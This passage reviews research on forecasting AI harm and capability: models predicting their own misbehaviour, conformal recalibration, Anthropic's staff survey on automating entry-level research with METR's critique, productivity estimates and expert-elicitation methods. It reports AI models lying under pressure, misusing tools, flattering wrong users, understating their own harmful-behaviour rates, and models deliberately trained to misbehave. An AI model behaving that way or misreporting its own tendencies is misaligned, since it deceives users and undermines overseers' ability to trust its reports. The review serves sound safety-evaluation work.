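As of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked a model for an upper quantile of the harm it might cause. The closest studies ask for the rate of harmful behaviour, the probability of a particular failure or a harmfulness rating.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests of behaviours such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to a user who is wrong. They compared the predictions with the rates measured in different situations. The twelve model configurations included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

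When a model had only a description of the situation, its predictions were almost unrelated to its behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.04. The models also underestimated their rates of harmful behaviour, by 19 percentage points on average and by 42 points on PropensityBench, one of the nine tests. Frontier models were no better than smaller ones at identifying which tendencies were their own.

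An upper quantile based on such a rate would be badly wrong. Suppose a model's stated rate of misbehavior is 1 percent and it performs 1,000 independent tasks. At that rate, the 0.99 quantile of the number of incidents is 18, but if the true rate is 20 percent, there will be about 200. A useful bound would have to allow for error in the stated rate, which matters far more here than chance variation.

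Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour better than asking it about itself, with a correlation of 0.16 instead of 0.04. Showing the model the exact test questions raised the correlation for questions about itself to 0.24, but asking the same questions about AI agents in general did at least as well, at 0.28. The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of other models, at 0.53. A developer may therefore lose little inside knowledge by asking a second model to forecast the first one's behaviour. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?* (2026) also reports that language models can estimate how strong a named AI system is before it has answered any questions.

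The low self-reports could be deliberate, since models gave higher rates when asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a method from surveys on sensitive topics, in which people say how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which ones. They found no sign that the models admitted to more when their individual answers were hidden in this way. This doesn't rule out dishonesty, but a general belief that AI assistants behave well, combined with a habit of describing themselves favourably, could explain the results.

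Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training. Forecasts that affect their own outcomes have the same problem.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, gave models the harder task of predicting whether training on a given dataset would make a model noticeably more likely to deceive, flatter or misbehave in other ways. Models predicting this about themselves had an AUROC of 0.448, slightly worse than guessing, while frontier models predicting it about other models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The models that predicted their own behavior were also less capable than the frontier models, so the difference may reflect general ability rather than poor self-knowledge.

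A specialised system did much better, with an AUROC of 0.801. One AI model rated the training data for signs of bad behaviour, and a simple statistical model combined those ratings with how often each failure had occurred across many earlier training runs. The self-forecasts didn't use those measured outcomes.

Some results suggest better self-knowledge. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* — 

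published in 2026 and covering 15 models, some of which researchers had trained to misbehave — reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between the models' stated harmful intentions and their measured harmfulness. Their ratings of their own harmfulness also tracked these intentions closely, with a correlation of 0.89. The two sets of results are compatible. A model trained to misbehave may be able to report that it is harmful overall, as these models did, without being able to predict which situations will bring the harm out, which is what Blandfort and Pawar tested.

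*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) asks for something closer to a forecast. Before answering a user, a model predicts how harmful an independent evaluator will find its answer on a scale from 1 to 5. This is still a single best guess about one answer, and it gives no information about the worst outcome in a hundred.

### Correcting forecasts with past errors

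If a forecaster's bounds have been too low in the past, a developer can raise new ones by an amount based on the earlier errors. Conformal recalibration does this with a guarantee on average coverage. For a 0.99 bound, the steps are:

1. For each of n past forecasts, subtract the stated bound from the outcome. The result is positive if the outcome exceeded the bound.
2. Sort the results from lowest to highest, and take the one in position k, where k is 0.99 × (n + 1), rounded up.
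3. Add that number to the next stated bound.

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the past ones, which means shuffling their order wouldn't change any probabilities. The new result is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 results. The chance that it is no higher than the result in position k is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 99 percent.

Epstein and colleagues used the two-sided version, which measures how far each answer lies outside its interval and moves both ends outwards by the same amount. Coverage rose to almost exactly the stated level. They also compared interval scores, which add a penalty for misses to the width of the interval. They report a 54 percent improvement overall, and their results by level show gains of about 25 percent for 90 percent intervals, 28 percent for 95 percent intervals and 59 percent for 99 percent intervals.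 The wider intervals scored better because the penalties they avoided were larger than the width they added.

Hobor and colleagues scaled the correction to the width of each interval, so more uncertain answers got larger corrections. This brought coverage close to 95 percent in most cases. Their formula extends the new interval by two to five times the original width on each side of the estimate. This makes it four to ten times as wide as the original, although they describe the intervals as needing to be two to five times as wide.

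The method needs many past cases. Position k can't be higher than n, so a 0.99 bound needs at least 99 resolved forecasts, or almost 25 years of quarterly ones. With forty quarterly forecasts, the highest level a developer can guarantee is 40/41, or 97.6 percent. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 cases for each model and topic, but the 95 percent guarantee needs at least 19.

Even 99 cases leave some risk, because the guarantee is an average over all the sets of past cases the developer might have had. A particular set has a 14 percent chance of producing a bound that outcomes exceed more than 2 percent of the time. The guarantee is also an average over different kinds of cases. If 1 percent of the questions concern severe accidents, the corrected bounds could fail on every one of them and still have 99 percent coverage.

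The past cases must also resemble the new one, and even small changes to a model can break this condition. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested sets of possible answers to multiple-choice questions. The sets should have contained the right answer 90 percent of the time, and they did when the model ran with the same settings as during calibration. When the settings differed, the rate fell to about 69 percent in the worst case. A correction based on last year's model may therefore not work for its successor.

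The developer has almost no resolved cases for recalibrating forecasts of catastrophic harm from a model's own actions, and the cases that matter most may look nothing like the ordinary incidents it has recorded. Recalibration can still improve forecasts of frequent events, such as minor incidents or benchmark scores. Applying the same correction to catastrophes would assume that the model's errors are about as large there as on routine questions.

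### Nobody trained these models on the pinball loss

In nearly all of these studies, researchers only prompted the models and graded their answers, so the errors are not evidence that the pinball loss rewards low bounds.

However, the models' 99 percent intervals were too narrow by the standard of the interval score, which is built from pinball losses. Epstein and colleagues more than halved this score by widening the intervals, so a forecaster trying to minimise it would have given wider ones from the start.

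Wording alone can noticeably change coverage. When Qin and Andriushchenko specified a 90 percent level instead of leaving it open, GPT-5.4's coverage rose from 68 to 75 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 67 to 74 percent. They suggest using their version of the interval score as a training reward.

Rewarding a model for the accuracy of its stated probabilities has already worked on a small scale. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation. At each step, the model stated the probability that it would eventually succeed. Most versions of the reward were based on the Brier score. Average calibration error fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12, and the model didn't get worse at the tasks. It learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling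 which of several attempts at the same task would succeed.

One of the rewards also included a small bonus for staying away from 0 and 100 percent. With the weights Hathidara used, a model that was certain to fail would maximise this reward by stating a 14 percent chance of success. Like smoothing the pinball loss, the bonus was meant to make training work better but moved the best answer away from the honest one.

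In a separate comparison, six rewards all improved the ranking of likely successes and failures by similar amounts. One was absolute error, which isn't a proper score because it rewards a forecaster for rounding every probability to 0 or 100 percent. A good ranking therefore doesn't show that a reward encourages honest probabilities.

The training on live tasks used 2,880 completed attempts, each of which clearly succeeded or failed. A developer could collect that many outcomes for routine tasks, but not for serious incidents.

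## How well do staff and experts estimate AI capability and harm?

When tests can no longer determine what a model can do, developers often ask their own staff. Staff have probably overstated how much AI speeds up their work. The main surveys collect best guesses or yes-or-no judgements rather than upper quantiles. Experts who give ranges tend to make them too narrow, though some ways of asking reduce this error.

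### Sixteen staff and a capability threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". If a model can, Anthropic's safety policy requires a written case that the company has reduced the risks from the model pursuing goals of its own. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests that earlier models had failed. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion that the model fell short mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, described in its *System Card* (2026).

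The survey asked whether the model had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and software around it. Eleven people called this unlikely, three called it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five more optimistic people, several of whom had given other answers inconsistent with this one, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

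Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) summarised the result as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold" and rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed this part of the report and found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one of the five participants as a no, although that person had never directly answered the question.

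METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. From the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also criticises the survey's design:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".
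- The survey's title and introduction told staff that it would help to rule the threshold in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Only people whose answers implied more risk got a follow-up message.
- METR's earlier experiments made it doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their own work.

Following up only with people who said yes could bias the count even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose six of the 16 really think the model will probably qualify, and everyone has a 20 percent chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, 6.8 people will say yes. Following up with them corrects two mistaken yeses but leaves 1.2 mistaken noes, so the final count averages 4.8 instead of 6. METR saw summaries of the actual follow-ups and found no sign of strong pressure.

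Anthropic later surveyed 18 staff about its next and much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One person thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of becoming one within three months. Anthropic didn't follow up with them, but suspected that a conversation would have lowered these numbers. The total of five is the same as for Opus 4.6 before the follow-up, and fewer people thought the stronger model was already good enough. Either the answers are very noisy or staff had come to expect more of an entry-level researcher.

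For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on its daily experience using the model, as judged by the executive responsible for its safety policy. By August 2026, the test had become whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic concluded that it hadn't, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, the technology site SiliconANGLE reported.

### What "unlikely" says about a quantile

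Let T be the time until the model can replace an entry-level researcher. Someone who puts the chance of this happening within three months below 50 percent puts the median of T above three months. An early arrival is the dangerous outcome, so a cautious developer needs a low quantile of T, such as the time by which the chance is only 1 percent. Fifteen people who each put the chance within three months at 40 percent give the same survey result as fifteen who each put it at 0.1 percent.

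METR recommends using a larger sample and either adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. If the 16 were a random sample of staff and all had answered no, up to 17 percent of staff could still think the answer was yes, at 95 percent confidence. A larger sample would narrow that range, but with the same options the survey still wouldn't measure the tail of anyone's beliefs.

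The same survey asked how much the model increased people's productivity. Estimates ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. Each answer is one person's best guess, so the range measures how much people disagree, and 700 percent is not an upper bound. The true value can lie outside the range if everyone shares a bias. Even people who give the same estimate may each be very unsure of it.

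### Felt and measured productivity

Anthropic employees' estimates of their productivity gains from AI rose quickly as models improved. In an earlier survey, they reported a gain of 50 percent. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true figure was probably somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought carefully about the question.

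People outside Anthropic gave smaller estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders. It asked in three ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. The median answer for speed was 3 times.

Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. For example, AI can save a researcher a lot of time building an unimportant interactive dashboard. METR therefore asked about value, which is closer to what matters for AI progress but harder to judge.

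METR also gives reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its own staff, who know about earlier gaps between felt and measured productivity, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more. Only one of the seven clearly seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work.

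Selection bias could also have inflated the results, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part. Answers differed noticeably between two questions about value that METR had designed to get roughly equivalent responses.

People's estimates of how much AI helps them can be far from the measured effect. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which 16 experienced developers worked on real software tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each one. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their working time by about 20 percent, when in fact it had added 19 percent.

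This result applies to early-2025 tools, and models have improved a lot since. METR ran a second experiment in late 2025, but it warns that both experiments are hard to interpret because of how the developers chose their tasks. If people pick some tasks because AI makes them easy, the time saved on those tasks is a poor measure of the value gained. Such experiments may also become more expensive as working without AI takes more effort.

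Surveys have generally reported larger gains than field experiments. But METR notes that most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so part of the difference may reflect real progress.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in claims about individual achievements. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff credited it with several major research contributions. Anthropic checked each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

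### What a fourfold gain would mean

Even an accurate answer can mislead if people disagree about what it measures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one reading of the fourfold figure, which it calls serial labour acceleration. On this reading, AI helps the company as much as if every employee did everything four times faster without AI, including meetings and thinking. The claim that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI is much weaker, because people would have chosen different work without it.

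Redwood, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, estimates what such an acceleration would do to AI progress. It assumes that research also needs computing power for experiments, so faster staff alone bring diminishing gains. It also assumes that about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. If staff work L times faster, the speed of AI progress relative to before is

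⅔ × L^a + ⅓,

where the exponent a measures how much research depends on labour rather than computing power. Redwood's best guess for a is 0.55, but it considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much depends on this choice.

| Exponent a | AI progress if staff work 4 times faster | Staff speed-up needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28 times | 39 times |
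| 0.3 | 1.34 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.76 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.09 times | 3.7 times |

Anthropic reported that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about fortyfold, roughly ten times what its staff reported. The first row shows that Redwood's formula gives this result only if the exponent a is about 0.25, slightly below its plausible range, so Redwood is sceptical of the estimate. Doubling the pace is one of Anthropic's criteria for dangerous automation, and if a is 0.7, a true fourfold productivity gain would already have met that criterion.

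Redwood doubts that the acceleration was anywhere near fourfold. Its own low-confidence guess is about 1.55 times, which under the formula implies that AI progress was about 18 percent faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also given a much lower figure than the company's staff. A comment under the forum version of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes him in February 2026 putting the total speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20 percent. The median answer in that month's staff survey was 100 percent. These figures could all be correct, because they are estimates of different quantities.

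### Asking experts for ranges

None of these surveys asked anyone how high the true value might be. Researchers in other fields have long asked experts for ranges when data are scarce, and have developed procedures to reduce bias in the answers.

The IDEA protocol, which biologists use to assess threats to species and ecosystems, has four stages: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the question and answer privately. They then see each other's anonymous answers and discuss the reasons for them, including any differences in how they understood the question. Each expert gives a second private answer, and a coordinator combines the second answers, usually with equal weights.

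Each question also has four steps. The expert gives:

1. the lowest plausible value;
2. the highest plausible value;
3. a best guess;
4. how confident they are, in percent, that the true value lies between the first two.

Starting with the extremes keeps people from settling on a best guess and adjusting too little from it. Letting them choose the confidence level saves them from working out what a 90 percent range feels like. When Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested this format on epidemiologists and ecologists in 2010, ranges meant to contain the true value 80 percent of the time did so 68 percent of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than in most earlier studies.

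The coordinator converts the ranges to a common confidence level, often by scaling them proportionally, which can make an upper bound too low. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10 incidents, their lowest and highest plausible values are 4 and 16, and they are 60 percent confident in that range. Proportional scaling to 90 percent puts the upper end at 10 + 6 × 90/60, or 19. If the expert's beliefs are normally distributed, the upper end should be 21.7, and the number of incidents has about a 10 percent chance of exceeding 19 instead of 5 percent.

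A Delphi study also asks experts to revise their answers, but usually without direct discussion. Between rounds, a moderator sends everyone a summary of the group's answers and reasons. The answers are anonymous, which makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. Unlike Anthropic's follow-up, a Delphi study gives everyone the chance to reconsider, whichever way they answered.

Answers usually converge over the rounds. People may have learned something, or they may just not want to be outliers. If an analyst uses the spread of answers to judge uncertainty, conformity alone will lower the upper bound.

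### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who have done well on questions with known answers. Each expert states their 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 quantiles for perhaps ten such questions, without knowing the answers. If the expert is calibrated, about 5 percent of the true values should fall below the lowest quantile, 45 percent in each of the two ranges between quantiles, and 5 percent above the highest. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from these shares at least as much as they did.

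Suppose that for one expert, no true values fall below the range, five fall in the lower middle part, four in the upper middle part and one above. The usual approximation gives a calibration score of 0.68. For a second expert with narrower ranges, the counts in the same order are two, three, two and three, and the score is 0.014. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so that experts can't earn a high weight by giving uselessly wide ones. But the narrowness measure usually varies much less between experts than the calibration score does, so the first expert will get nearly all the weight.

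A developer could test its experts on questions whose answers are known, such as last quarter's incident count in another department or the benchmark score of a model that staff haven't seen. This works only if skill on these questions carries over to the forecasts the developer needs. Ten questions are also too few to test the upper tail well, since on average only 0.5 of the ten outcomes would fall above a calibrated expert's 0.95 quantiles.

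### Averaging bounds can hide a danger

How a coordinator combines the answers can matter more than the quality of any one answer. Suppose two experts estimate how many research tasks a new model will complete. One expects about 10 and the other about 30. Each expert's belief is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, so their 0.95 quantiles are 13.3 and 33.3.

Averaging the two bounds, as users of IDEA often do, gives 23.3. But if the experts are equally likely to be right, the model has a 50 percent chance of completing more than 23.3 tasks. Cooke's method averages the experts' probability distributions instead. With equal weights, the 0.95 quantile of the combined distribution is 32.6, close to the more worried expert's bound. Averaging the bounds causes little error when experts roughly agree, but they often disagree about AI risk.

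### Human and simulated experts in models of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) uses expert estimates to model harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each of its nine models combines estimates of the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. Human experts in a Delphi study, and language models simulating experts, estimated how these factors would change as AI systems score higher on cybersecurity benchmarks. A simulation then drew repeatedly from the resulting distributions to produce a distribution of total harm.

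The simulation is necessary because multiplying the upper quantiles of several factors doesn't generally give the same quantile of their product. Suppose harm is the product of four independent factors, and the logarithm of each is normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Multiplying their 0.95 quantiles gives a level that harm exceeds only about once in 2,000 cases, instead of once in 20. If the factors always rise and fall together, the product of the quantiles is exactly the 0.95 quantile of harm. A bound on total harm therefore depends on both how uncertain each factor is and how the factors are related.

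The simulated experts gave less varied estimates than the human ones. This is a problem for an upper quantile, because part of a group's uncertainty comes from disagreement among its members. Suppose each expert's beliefs have a standard deviation of 1. If their best guesses also vary, with a standard deviation of 2, the 0.95 quantile of the combined distribution is 3.7 above the average best guess. If the best guesses have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the quantile is 1.8 above the average. If the more varied group is right about the uncertainty, the outcome has a 21 percent chance of exceeding that second value, instead of the intended 5 percent.

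Agreement among simulated experts is also weak evidence that they are right. Personas prompted from one model share its training data and many of its blind spots, and language models already tend to give ranges that are too narrow. However, simulated experts are cheap to run, so a developer can test them on hundreds of questions with known answers before relying on them.

### Rewriting the staff survey

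A developer that wants an upper quantile from its staff needs to ask about a quantity it will later measure. Nobody will observe whether a model with better tools "could" have replaced a researcher. METR's respondents predicted that AI would multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, but the natural way to check this is to ask them again. Their predictions could match their later answers perfectly even if both were wrong about the value of their work.

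Here is one way to rewrite the question about entry-level researchers:

> On 1 June, we will randomly pick 100 tasks that entry-level researchers in your area completed in the previous three months and that took them at least two days each. We will give the tasks to our best model, with the tools then in normal use and no human help. The model succeeds at a task if reviewers who don't know who did the work judge its result to be at least as good as the researcher's. What number of successes do you think the model has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding?

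The question specifies the quantile and the date without suggesting which answer the developer hopes for. The developer would have to make sure that the researchers' solutions aren't in the model's training data or in files it can open. The developer should also ask for a median, to help show whether someone who gives a low bound expects little from the model or is too confident.

A ratio based on time saved would be easier to collect but harder to use. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) defines the time savings factor as the estimated time a task would have taken without AI, divided by the estimated time with it. The time with AI is estimated from records of people's activity, but nobody observes the time without it, so a bound on this ratio would partly be a bound on the estimator's mistakes.

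Staff and experts should each answer privately, discuss the question and then answer again. The developer should keep both sets of answers and can score them with the pinball loss at τ = 0.95. If the model completes 42 tasks, someone who gave 30 as their 95th percentile gets a penalty of 11.4, and someone who gave 60 gets 0.9. The answers should come from people who don't gain from a low estimate, or the developer will have to allow for that motive.

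Sixteen answers to one question count as one test because they share an outcome. A developer that asks about ten research areas each quarter will have forty outcomes after a year. If these are independent, a group whose 0.95 quantiles are correct has a 5 percent chance of seeing five or more outcomes above those quantiles. A group whose stated 0.95 quantiles are really 0.8 quantiles has a 92 percent chance. Correlated outcomes would make the evidence weaker, but still much stronger than a survey that nobody can score.

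A record of this kind would also help the developer decide whom to ask. Anthropic deliberately included ordinary users as well as enthusiasts, METR suggests managers or productivity researchers, and Redwood prefers employees who have thought hard about what the question means. The developer could ask all of these groups, score their forecasts, and learn whose bounds hold.

The same method works for harms that occur often enough to count, such as dangerous actions by a model that an internal monitor blocks. For catastrophes, the developer could still give more weight to people who have set good bounds on ordinary incidents. This assumes that the same people are also good at judging extreme incidents, which is untested.
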